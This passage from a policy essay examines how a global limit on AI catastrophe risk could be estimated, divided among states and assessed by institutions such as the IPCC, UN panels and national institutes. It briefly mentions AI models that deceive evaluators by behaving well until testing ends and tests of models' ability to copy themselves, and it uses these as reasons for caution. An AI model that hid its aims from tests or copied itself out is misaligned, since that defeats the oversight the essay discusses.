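Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule still blocks the project, because blocking is worth 0 and testing first is worth −1.4 in the worst case. A robust approach would probably favor testing first, which is never more than 1.4 units worse than the best alternative. Blocking can be 1.9 units worse, and allowing the project at once can be 18 units worse. Testing also reduces the third expert's estimate from 20% to 1%, so all three experts would agree that the project met the limit.

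The conclusion depends on how reliable the test is. To bring the third expert's estimate down to 2%, the test would have to detect the danger at least nine times in ten, but a deceptive AI system might behave well until the test was over. Analysts would therefore need to include models in which the test fails. They would also have to decide which models to include, so the method moves some of the dispute about probabilities into that choice.

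Ambiguity can also lead people to favor what they already do. Ellsberg noted that the risks of a familiar course of action seem known, although this confidence may come from ignoring "some treacherous possibilities". A government used to rapid AI development might see a treaty as the uncertain option, while one that had never permitted such development would see allowing it as the uncertain option.

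### When the safety calculation is wrong

A developer might hope to avoid these disputes by calculating a risk so small that every expert's estimate would fall below the limit. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a tiny calculated risk can't settle the matter. If a safety report concludes that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full probability includes the possibility of a mistake:

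P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the risk of catastrophe from a flawed argument is 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the risk in the report, and the original calculation hardly affects it. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both figures in their example and get about 1 in a million.

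A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

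Mistakes can also lie in the theory or the model. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years from its heat, without knowing that radioactive decay adds heat. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

One safety analysis of the collider on Long Island put the risk from a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion a year, but the argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected limit on the risk was even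 lower, so the flaw did no harm in this case. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes another analysis of the same collider, which called a bound of 1 in 5,000 "a comfortable margin of error". A revised version gave a bound of 1 in 50,000 after Kent pointed out problems.

Some physicists have cited far smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough to support such a figure, and the same is true of the tiny budgets in the risk contracts proposal.

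The chance that a safety argument is flawed limits how low a risk a developer can credibly claim under an AI budget. If that chance is 1 in 100, and a flaw would leave a 10% risk, the project's risk should be counted as at least 0.1%. Ten such projects could use up a budget of 1%, however small their calculated risks.

The chance that a model is wrong and the risk if it is wrong are both imprecise. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that no model can be used to estimate either of these for itself. If the chance of a flaw is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and the risk given a flaw is between 0.1% and 10%, multiplying the two gives a range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. The argument from faulty calculations is therefore a reason to distrust very low estimates, but it doesn't provide a precise replacement.

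Using several independent arguments can reduce the risk that a safety conclusion is wrong. Physicists assessing the safety of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black hole it created would evaporate. They also argued that if black holes didn't evaporate, those created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team try to show that a project is dangerous while another assesses it objectively. But a deceptive AI model could undermine several safety arguments at once, just as it could defeat several safeguards.

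One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. They accept that their own argument could be wrong. But even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong, a reported risk of 1 in a billion would rise to about 1 in 10 million in their example.

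### Evidence that widens the range

New evidence can make an imprecise probability less precise, an effect philosophers call dilation. Suppose everyone on a panel thinks an AI model has a 1.5% chance of being dangerous, and the developer proposes a new test that half of safe models pass. Some members think only 10% of dangerous models would pass. Others think 90% would, because dangerous models would hide their aims.

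If the model passes, the first group lowers its estimate to 0.3% and the second raises its to 2.7%. If the model fails, the two estimates are reversed. Either result widens the range from exactly 1.5% to between 0.3% and 2.7%. With a 2% limit on the upper value, the project is acceptable before the test and unacceptable after it. A developer who knew this would have good reason not to run the test.

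Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that nobody on the panel has reasoned badly. The members agreed about the risk but disagreed from the start about what the test would mean, and the result exposed this. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, also show that evidence can make people less opinionated under a much broader class of theories, so giving up imprecise probabilities might not avoid the problem.

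These replies support the theory more strongly than the limit. If members keep equal weights, a rule based on the arithmetic mean would keep the panel's estimate close to 1.5% after either result, but it would also hide that the test had settled nothing. A budget that used the upper value would have to make important tests compulsory, and the panel should first study how well each test separates safe models from dangerous ones.

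### When the upper value stays high

The other main objection is that if the upper value never falls below the limit, regulators will reject every project, however much evidence developers collect. An expert who starts at 20% will reach 2% only after seeing evidence that is about 12 times as likely if the project is safe as if it is dangerous. An expert who starts at 90% needs evidence that is about 440 times as likely, and no evidence will change the mind of an expert who is certain of catastrophe. In the extreme case, a set that includes every probability from 0 to 100% stays that wide after any ordinary evidence. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines this problem, which philosophers call belief inertia.

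Cautious rules can also go wrong when regulators judge decisions one at a time. Elga imagines two bets on a coin of unknown bias. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Someone who assumes the worst about each bet may refuse both, although accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Similarly, a regulator might reject one AI project that helps attackers and another that helps defenders, even if approving both would be safer than approving neither.

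Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, disputes Elga's claim that imprecise theories can't handle such choices. At least one decision rule forbids refusing both bets, and Elga has since acknowledged this, although critics say the rule leads to odd choices in other cases. A global budget already partly solves the problem, because regulators would assess the total risk of all approved projects, but they would still have to consider projects together before rejecting any of them.

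Some philosophers deny that paralysis is a flaw in the theory. They argue that if the evidence doesn't show which option is better, the theory shouldn't rank the options. But a regulator has to do something, and refusing to decide has the same effect as choosing the treaty's default.

The parties could make paralysis less likely by controlling which estimates enter the set. If panel members record in advance how particular events would change their estimates, the parties could leave out anyone who names no evidence that would move their estimate across the limit. This rule would exclude both people who are certain that AI is safe and people who are certain that it is fatal. It would not exclude the expert whose estimate is 20%, but developers would know what evidence could bring that estimate below the limit.

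## Dividing a limit among states

Even if the parties agree on a limit and on how to estimate the risk, they still have to decide how much of that risk each state may create. Governments have argued over how to divide carbon emissions since 1992, when the UN climate convention called on them to act according to their "common but differentiated" responsibilities and their capabilities. They have never adopted a formula, but researchers have calculated each country's share under the main proposals.

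### Rules for sharing carbon

Van den Berg (2019), in *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways*, compares these rules:

- Grandfathering divides the budget in proportion to current emissions, on the grounds that long use creates a right.
- Equal shares per person divide it in proportion to population.
- Gradual convergence starts from current emissions and moves toward equal shares per person by a set date, such as 2050.
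- Ability to pay requires larger cuts from richer countries.
- Historical responsibility counts past emissions, so a country that emitted a lot per person has less left.
- Greenhouse development rights combine responsibility for past emissions with ability to pay.

The main comparison uses a world budget of 1,075 billion tonnes of CO2 for 2011 to 2100. Under grandfathering, the United States would get 160 billion tonnes, about 30 years of its emissions. Under greenhouse development rights, its share would be below minus 300 billion tonnes, so it would have to stop emitting at once and also remove CO2 from the air or pay other countries to make cuts. The two shares differ by more than 40% of the world's budget.

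Choices within a single rule also affect each state's share. Under greenhouse development rights, counting emissions from 1990 instead of 1850 gives the United States and the EU about 90 to 100 billion tonnes more, and China 95 billion less. Supporters of a later date can argue that early emitters did not know the harm they were causing, a point that *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024) mentions. Van den Berg and the project's other researchers, who came from several countries, chose their default settings by answering a questionnaire themselves, and they rarely all agreed.

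Grandfathering also creates a bad incentive if governments repeat it. *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues, 2025) shows that paths starting from present emissions reward countries for past inaction, and that the reward grows with each update.

### National shares in court

Two courts have used national shares without settling on a formula. In 2021, the German Federal Constitutional Court considered a budget that a government advisory council had calculated from Germany's 1.1% share of world population. The budget allowed Germany to emit 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020, for a 67% chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C. The emissions allowed under Germany's climate law would have used up slightly more than 6 billion tonnes of this by 2030.

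The court found the figure too uncertain to serve as an exact benchmark, so it did not strike down the amounts allowed before 2030. But it held that Germany could not choose its share arbitrarily or escape its duty by arguing that nobody could determine the share. It also found the law partly unconstitutional because the law left too much of the burden until after 2030 without adequate planning.

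In January 2026, The Hague District Court (2026) ruled on a case that Greenpeace had brought for the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The court faulted the Dutch government for never clearly stating how much of the remaining global carbon budget it was claiming. It also faulted the government for assuming emissions per person well above the world average and not explaining why this was fair. The judges didn't require a national carbon budget as such. In April, the government announced that it would appeal (Dutch News, *Dutch government will appeal against Bonaire climate ruling*, 2026).

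An AI treaty could borrow this approach and require each state to declare and defend its share. That would expose the most self-serving claims, but the declared shares could still add up to more than the limit.

### The same rules applied to AI

The most direct attempt to apply these rules to AI is Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, part of a draft website about limiting the risk of handing tasks to AI systems. The site's *About This Site* page says that Ozzie Gooen was the main author, with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, and that they produced roughly 100,000 words in a few days. It also warns that some numbers and citations may be invented and that nobody has tested the recommendations, so the site is a source of ideas rather than evidence.

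Its version of grandfathering gives a developer with 20% of the world's AI computing power 20% of the risk budget. If states divided the budget this way, their shares would depend on whose figures they used. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%. A Chinese white paper cited in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) gives China 39% of "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31%. The two sources probably count different equipment.

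| Rule | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, American estimate | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Computing power, Chinese estimate | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| Half computing power (American estimate), half population | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| Equal shares for 193 states | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| COSPAR's Mars shares, with China in place of the Soviet Union | 44% | 44% | 12% |

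The American share of the limit varies almost 150-fold depending on the rule used to divide it. Under a limit of 1%, one rule would allow American developers a combined risk of 0.75%, while another would allow about 0.005%.

Dividing the limit by computing power favors the states that build first. If governments announced that they would measure computing power in two years, each would have a reason to build as many data centers as possible before then. This could worsen the race before the treaty took effect. American technology companies are already spending about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers.

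Sharing by population would favor India, China and many countries with no advanced AI industry. Equal shares for every state would favor the smallest states. A developer could register in a country of 50,000 people and use an allowance as large as India's, much as shipowners register vessels in countries with lenient rules. Gooen's site divides the budget equally among AI systems instead of people, which would encourage developers to split one system into ten.

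A state's safety record seems a more relevant basis, since using it would reward developers for preventing accidents. But it would also reward them for hiding accidents, and a newcomer would have no record. The site's version of the ability-to-pay rule, by contrast, gives smaller budgets to teams with advanced safety skills, because they can do more checking, and larger ones to early-stage projects. This may make sense for carbon, but for AI it could give the largest allowances to the people least able to control their systems. Early projects may be less dangerous because their models are weaker, but in that case they don't need a large allowance.

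Historical responsibility would count most heavily against the United States, where developers have trained most of the leading models. They could not easily plead ignorance, since some of them have warned of catastrophe for years. However, the case for holding states responsible for past risks is weaker for AI than for carbon, because most past AI risk does not persist as emitted carbon does.

Gradual convergence is the usual compromise, and the half-and-half row in the table is a simple version of it. But it may be too slow for AI. If most of the danger comes in the next ten years, a plan that reaches equal shares in 2050 is close to grandfathering during those years.

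Rivalry narrows the choice further. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of China in AI. An American government that shared this view would probably accept only the two divisions in the table that give it the larger share, and China would have little reason to agree to either.

### Buying and selling permits

Trading could make the initial division matter less, since a state with too small a share could buy more. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes permits for computing power, which cloud companies already measure and bill. A regulator would cap the total computing power for high-stakes training runs. Independent evaluators would give each developer a multiplier, so developers with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Auction revenue could pay for auditors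 and testing in poorer countries.

The cap would limit risk only if the multipliers matched the danger. Suppose a careful developer has a multiplier of 0.5 and a reckless one has a multiplier of 2, but the reckless developer's work is 100 times as dangerous per unit of computing power. If the careful developer gives up 100 units, it frees 50 permits, enough for the reckless one to use 25 more units. If the careful developer's risk is 1 per unit, the trade removes 100 and adds 2,500, so total risk rises although the number of permits stays the same. Christoph accepts that computing power is not the same as harm and that developers might split up their training runs to avoid the rules.

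Other proposals for trading in computing power have different aims. "Plan A", a 2026 scenario by Larsen and colleagues, would have countries cap their production of computing power and robots. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes how companies would bid for permits and the state would pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Plan A's cap limits growth to one doubling a year, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, but does not limit the probability of catastrophe. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would cap only the computing power that companies use to run models for consumers, on the grounds that a cap on training would be too harsh for research. A catastrophe budget would have to cover training, because training produces the most capable new systems.

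States could instead trade probability directly, as the 2016 risk contracts proposal suggested. But if buyers estimated their own risk, a developer that underestimated its risk tenfold could take ten times as much risk on the same 0.1% permit, so it could afford to outbid a rival with a more accurate estimate. Permits would tend to go to the most overconfident developers unless someone else made the estimates.

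### Why probabilities divide less cleanly than tonnes

The danger from one state's AI project can depend heavily on whether another state has one too, whereas a tonne of CO2 from Ohio causes about the same warming whether or not someone in Shanghai also emits one.

Suppose two states each have a project that would carry a 1% risk of catastrophe if the other project did not exist. With both running, each state cuts its safety tests short to stay ahead, and the risk from each project rises to 3%. If the two projects then fail independently, the total risk is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%. Without the race, the total would be 1 − 0.99², or 2.0%. Racing therefore adds 3.9 percentage points of risk, none of which either state would create alone.

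If the limit is 2%, each of two states might receive a share of 1%. Inspectors who assessed each project as if the other did not exist would approve both, and the world would face almost three times the permitted risk.

One way to assign the extra risk is by marginal share, the amount by which the total would fall if a state dropped out. Here that is 5.9 − 1, or 4.9 points for each state, so the two shares add up to 9.8 points, far more than the actual total of 5.9. The Shapley value, from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids this by averaging what a state adds over every order in which the states could join one at a time. A state adds 1 point if it joins first and 4.9 if it joins second, for an average of 2.95, and the two shares add up to 5.9.

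| Method | State A | State B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if the other project did not exist | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Marginal share | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Shapley share | 2.95% | 2.95% | 5.9% |

Financial analysts have used Shapley shares to divide the risk of a banking crisis among banks and countries. The shares always add up to the total, as *Interconnected risk contributions* (2014) points out, and a participant that never changes the risk gets a share of zero. The method also handles overlapping risks. If a flaw common to both projects created a single 1% risk, whether one or both states went ahead, each state's marginal share would be zero but its Shapley share would be 0.5%.

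The resulting split may be unfair. Suppose that A's project alone would carry a risk of only 0.2% and B's alone would carry 1.8%, but the total with racing is still 5.9%. A's Shapley share is then 2.15%, almost eleven times the risk it would create alone, even if B started the race. The formula splits the extra risk from racing equally because it ignores who actually joined first. Assigning all of it to the newcomer would favor whoever started early, as grandfathering does.

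Shapley shares also give states too little reason to stop. If A ended its project in the original example, world risk would fall by 4.9 points, but A's charge would fall by only 2.95. B's charge would fall by the other 1.95, even though B had done nothing. Parties could credit A with the full 4.9, but they could not promise full credit to both states, because the two credits would add up to more than the total risk.

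An agreement to stop racing would help more than any of these formulas. If both projects continued but took the time to complete their safety tests, the total risk would drop from 5.9% to 2.0%. The two states could agree on minimum testing periods without deciding which of them was responsible for the extra risk.

Calculating Shapley shares requires estimating the risk for every combination of participants. With two states, that means three estimates; with five, it means 31. *Measurement and Internalization of Systemic Risk in a Global Banking Network* (2014) covers the banking systems of 182 countries, which have 2^182 combinations, too many to calculate one by one. Few countries have frontier AI projects, so the arithmetic would be manageable, but the estimates would be difficult because all but one of the combinations are hypothetical. Experts already disagree about the risk today, and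 they would also have to estimate what it would be if, for example, China had no frontier AI.

Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting* recommends both Shapley values and explicit rules for combining risks, like those in a reactor's fault tree. A race between two projects doesn't fit an ordinary fault tree well, because one project's existence changes the other's failure rate. Estimators would have to treat the race as a separate cause of failure in both projects.

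### Companies, copies and countries without developers

National shares also assume that each project belongs to one state. In late 2025, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and they have data centers in many countries. An American company might train a model in the United Arab Emirates and sell it in India. If the treaty counted the project against the host country's share, companies would look for hosts with unused shares. The host might also have little control over the project. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that control depends on who owns the equipment and who supplies the parts, as well as on where the equipment is.

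Climate policy has a similar gap for international flights and shipping. The Hague District Court noted that Dutch targets do not fully include these emissions, although Schiphol and Rotterdam are major hubs. To avoid this, an AI treaty could count a project's risk against the allowance of the country where the developer has its headquarters, and forbid other members from hosting a project that has no allowance. A developer could still move its headquarters to a country outside the treaty, so members would also need to deny such companies chips and customers.

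The risk from copies of a model is harder to assign to a state. If a developer in one country publishes a model's weights, or a foreign government steals them, the danger may come from a country that never trained anything. Proving who took a copy could be impossible. A simpler rule would count the chance of a leak against the original state's share in advance. Suppose a model carries a risk of 0.1% in its developer's hands and 1% after a theft, and there is a 20% chance of theft. The model would count as a risk of 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1%, or 0.28%. Better security would lower this figure, and publishing the weights would raise it to the full risk of unrestricted use. Because this rule counts nothing against the thief, the treaty would need a separate penalty for theft.

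Most states have no frontier developer but would bear the harm from a catastrophe. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database, according to a chart by Poleg. Equal shares per person would give all other countries together 79% of the permits, which they could sell or withhold. If they withheld them all, the permitted risk would fall by almost four-fifths, so this rule would give people outside the AI industry real power over how much danger they faced.

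The two AI powers would probably resist for the same reason, and they would also object to the cost. For comparison, *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (Dekker, Daioglou and colleagues, 2025) calculates that fair carbon shares would imply between $0.5 trillion and $7.4 trillion in international finance in 2030. Payments could compensate poorer countries for missing out on AI's benefits, but they could not compensate anyone for extinction.

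A state may also reject other states' estimate of its risk. Suppose a government puts its project's risk at 0.1%, other members put it at 1%, and the government's share of the budget is 0.5%. A treaty that used the government's figure until the dispute ended would let the project continue for as long as the government kept arguing, while using the higher figure would let rivals stop a competitor by making an accusation. A critique of Plan A titled *AI 2040* objects that the scenario would settle such disputes by a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout", which it compares to brute force. A temporary figure between the two, with a deadline for a decision, would limit what either side could gain by delay.

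### One standard for every developer

Instead of dividing a limit among states, the parties could set the same maximum risk for every AI system, wherever its developer is. Koessler and colleagues discuss risk thresholds of this kind. With a uniform threshold, a company would gain nothing by moving between member states, and no government would have to accept a smaller share than its rival.

However, as with reactors, a common standard controls the total only if something else limits the number of systems. With an overall limit of 0.013% a year and a standard of 0.001% per system, the world could have only 13 systems. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes the same weakness in pollution schemes that set a baseline for each company, since total emissions can keep rising as the economy grows.

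Assessors would also have to judge each system under real conditions. In the two-state example, a standard of 1% would block both projects while they were racing, because each would carry a risk of 3%. If the states ended the race, both projects would pass.

National shares can limit total risk however many developers there are, because a new developer has to fit within its country's existing share. This works only if the shares cover every source of risk, including copied models, and the risk estimates include the effects of racing. A share assigned to a state outside the treaty would not limit that state's risk.

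As long as two countries do nearly all the frontier training, a common standard combined with a cap on the number of systems looks more practical than national shares. It would need no Shapley values, and inspectors could count large training runs more easily than check a probability. The parties would still have to decide who got the 13 places under the cap, so the rules for sharing carbon would come up again.

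## Who could produce an authoritative estimate

Nobody publishes an estimate of AI risk that the United States, China and the leading AI companies all accept. An institution that wanted to produce one would have to pass four tests. It would need access to evidence that companies hold, independence from anyone who wants a particular answer, and enough speed to keep up with new models. Rival states would also have to accept its findings. Each candidate fails at least one test:

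| Candidate | Access to company evidence | Independence | Speed | Acceptance by rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body like the IPCC | Published research only | Fairly strong | Five to eight years per report | Strong until recently |
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly published research | Fairly strong | Yearly, with updates | China takes part, the US does not |
| UN scientific panel | Mostly published research | Fairly strong | Yearly | China voted for it, the US against |
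| National AI security institutes | Good, but mostly voluntary | Depends on their governments | Weeks | Weak |
| International inspectorate | Strong, if states agreed | Fairly strong | Years to set up | Untested for AI |
| Forecasting panel | Public information | Depends on who picks the members | Monthly | Untested |
| Markets and insurers | Public information | Traders may have a stake | Continuous | Untested |

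### How the IPCC works

The UN's weather and environment agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and nearly every government belongs to it. It assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Governments and scientific organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists chooses a team for each chapter. The authors work unpaid and respond to reviewers' comments on their drafts. For the 2021 volume on the physical climate, 234 authors responded to more than 78,000 comments.

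The IPCC's standard terms for likelihood and confidence let readers compare findings from different chapters. But the lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%. An AI panel would have to extend the scale, because a 0.9% chance of extinction and a one-in-a-billion chance would otherwise get the same label.

Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, and the authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. This makes it harder for a government to dismiss the findings later, since its own delegates agreed to them, but it also lets governments remove what they dislike. In one 2014 summary, they deleted graphs and text that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the groupings might have affected which countries had to reduce emissions. Governments would probably also remove a sentence that attributed most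 AI risk to American or Chinese developers.

Approval by governments doesn't guarantee lasting acceptance either. Governments approved the summary of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, but two months later, at that year's climate talks, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Kuwait and the United States refused to "welcome" the report. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

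The process is also slow. The IPCC's official carbon budget dates from 2021. An unofficial team led by the climate scientist Piers Forster publishes annual updates in a scientific journal, without asking governments to approve the text. Many of its members have written IPCC chapters, and they apply the IPCC's methods to new data. Governments already know these methods, so they can use the new figures without reopening the whole assessment. A team publishing annual estimates for AI would lack this advantage until an official body agreed on a method for it to follow.

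The IPCC can rely on published research because thermometers, satellites and ice cores provide evidence that scientists anywhere can check. But much of the evidence about AI is held inside companies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that leading developers have internal systems more capable than those they release, and often do not disclose their training data. An AI panel that waited for published studies could miss the most dangerous models.

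### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contribute, including more than 30 writers and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers have full discretion over the content, so governments don't have to approve each line. The report makes no policy recommendations.

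Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, provide the staff, and the British government owns the copyright. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers could reject the companies' comments but could not check what the companies chose to leave out. The advisory panel includes a Chinese nominee but no American one, although the United States had backed the first edition.

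The 2026 edition gives no probability for losing control of AI. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" and report that experts disagree about it. They also write that computer scientists "cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances" that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviors. For AI's future abilities, they do include forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

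The report also goes out of date quickly. The edition published in February 2026 covered research from before December 2025, and stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Three months later, METR's result for the Mythos preview was about three hours. Bengio's team has tried to keep up by publishing shorter updates. The first came nine months after the original 2025 report, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. A second, by Bengio, Busch and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, covered safeguards and risk management.

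### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The members include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian, and they serve for three years in a personal capacity. Minkara, of the UN's information office in Washington, reports that they come from companies, governments, universities and civil society.

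The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States had asked for the vote and objected to the panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

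The panel first met in March 2026 and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July, which is fast for an international body. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government. The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation.

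The preliminary report warns that the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it gives no overall probability. It does quote numerical forecasts for the economy, including a median estimate that AI will add about 1.2% a year to American productivity growth by 2030. The panel also says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about some subjects, including AI-assisted biological attacks.

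Both groups have good reasons to avoid a single figure. Their members would probably disagree by several orders of magnitude, and a number without a sound method could damage their credibility on everything else. But the UN panel could ask each member for a separate estimate and publish all the estimates, which would require no consensus. Governments would then at least know how far apart the members were.

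Two restrictions limit the panel's usefulness for a budget. The Assembly confined it to non-military matters, so it could not estimate the risk from AI in nuclear command or autonomous weapons. It also has no power to demand company data. According to the United Nations report, even government experts mostly receive only the test data that developers choose to share.

The UN panel and the Safety Report are not independent. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and at least two other panel members were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, which the panel cites repeatedly. If both gave the same probability, that would be weaker evidence than the same estimate from two independent groups.

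### National institutes

Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have government institutes that test advanced AI models. These institutes have much better access to models than the international panels do. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that a voluntary arrangement in the United States can give the government up to 30 days with a new model before its release. That is enough time for many capability tests, but the arrangement depends on companies' consent and may not cover models they use only internally.

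The institutes measure models' abilities rather than the chance of catastrophe. Britain's institute, for example, has tested whether models can carry out the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers. Bengio and colleagues report that two older models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent on other steps.

A national institute is also only as independent as its government allows. In 2025, Britain and the United States removed "safety" from their institutes' names as they changed priorities. Officials who want their country to lead in AI may not welcome a finding that its best model is too dangerous to release, and a rival government would have reason to doubt a finding that the model was safe.

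Joint testing could help with this, and the institutes have had an international network since 2024. But China is not a member, and the UN panel lists the network among forums it calls partial and ad hoc. Britain and China could each test the same model on the same agreed tasks and publish their results at the same time. The developer would have to trust both countries with its model, however, and an American company might refuse to give China access.

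### An international inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material into weapons. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that don't have nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declarations with measurements, seals and camera records. In 1992, the IAEA found evidence in its samples that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. A similar agency for AI could check data centers and large training runs, and examine companies' unreleased models.

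IAEA inspectors count kilograms of plutonium and uranium and don't estimate the chance of nuclear war. An AI inspectorate could supply reliable facts about models and safeguards, but somebody else would have to turn them into a probability. AI would also be harder to track than nuclear material, because a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original.

The IAEA's record on the other tests is discouraging. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, it opened in 1957, and the treaty that requires most states to accept full inspections took effect only in 1970. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept inspections only at civilian sites they offer. If the leading AI powers got the same privilege, inspectors would have the least access to the countries with the most advanced systems. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and expelled the inspectors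 in 2002.

### Standing forecasters

A standing forecasting panel needs no treaty. It can also produce an overall probability of catastrophe every month, which none of the institutions above does. Its main weaknesses are that forecasters work from public information and that the estimate depends heavily on who joins, as the gap between the two camps in the 2023 debate showed.

If national institutes shared confidential test results with a small panel, its members would have better evidence than today's forecasters. Rival states could each nominate some of the members. The organisers should then publish the estimates grouped by nominating state, without members' names, to show whether Chinese nominees rated American projects as more dangerous than American nominees did. Agreement between rival states' nominees would be more convincing than a median from a panel chosen by one government.

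### Why markets cannot price extinction

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. A price of 3 cents suggests that traders put the probability at around 3%. Many economists trust markets more than panels because prices change within minutes and traders who are wrong lose money.

Prediction markets don't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2036 is worth nothing to a buyer who only wants the payment, even one who considers extinction certain. The reverse contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives, also fails, because it pays in every future in which its owner is alive, just as a safe bond does. At 4% interest, it should cost about 68 cents for ten years, whether traders think the risk is 0.01% or 50%.

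People have tried to avoid this problem with loans. Someone who doubts the danger pays a believer $100 now, and the believer returns $200 in ten years if people still exist. That is an interest rate of 7.2% a year. But bank loans would also go unpaid after extinction, so a believer who can borrow from a bank at 5% should do that instead. The terms of the bet would therefore depend on how easily the believer could borrow rather than on how likely extinction was.

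Interest rates might partly reflect how likely savers think extinction is. If savers thought there was a 1% chance each year that everyone would die, they should want roughly one percentage point more interest to postpone spending. But rates also rise when people expect faster growth, which AI might also cause. A risk of 0.013% a year would add only about a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to detect among ordinary movements in rates.

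Markets could price smaller disasters, such as an AI cyberattack that caused $100 billion in damage. But regulators would have to be careful about using those prices to approve projects. If a low price allowed a company to release a model worth $10 billion, the company could afford to lose many millions of dollars pushing the price down.

### What insurers can estimate

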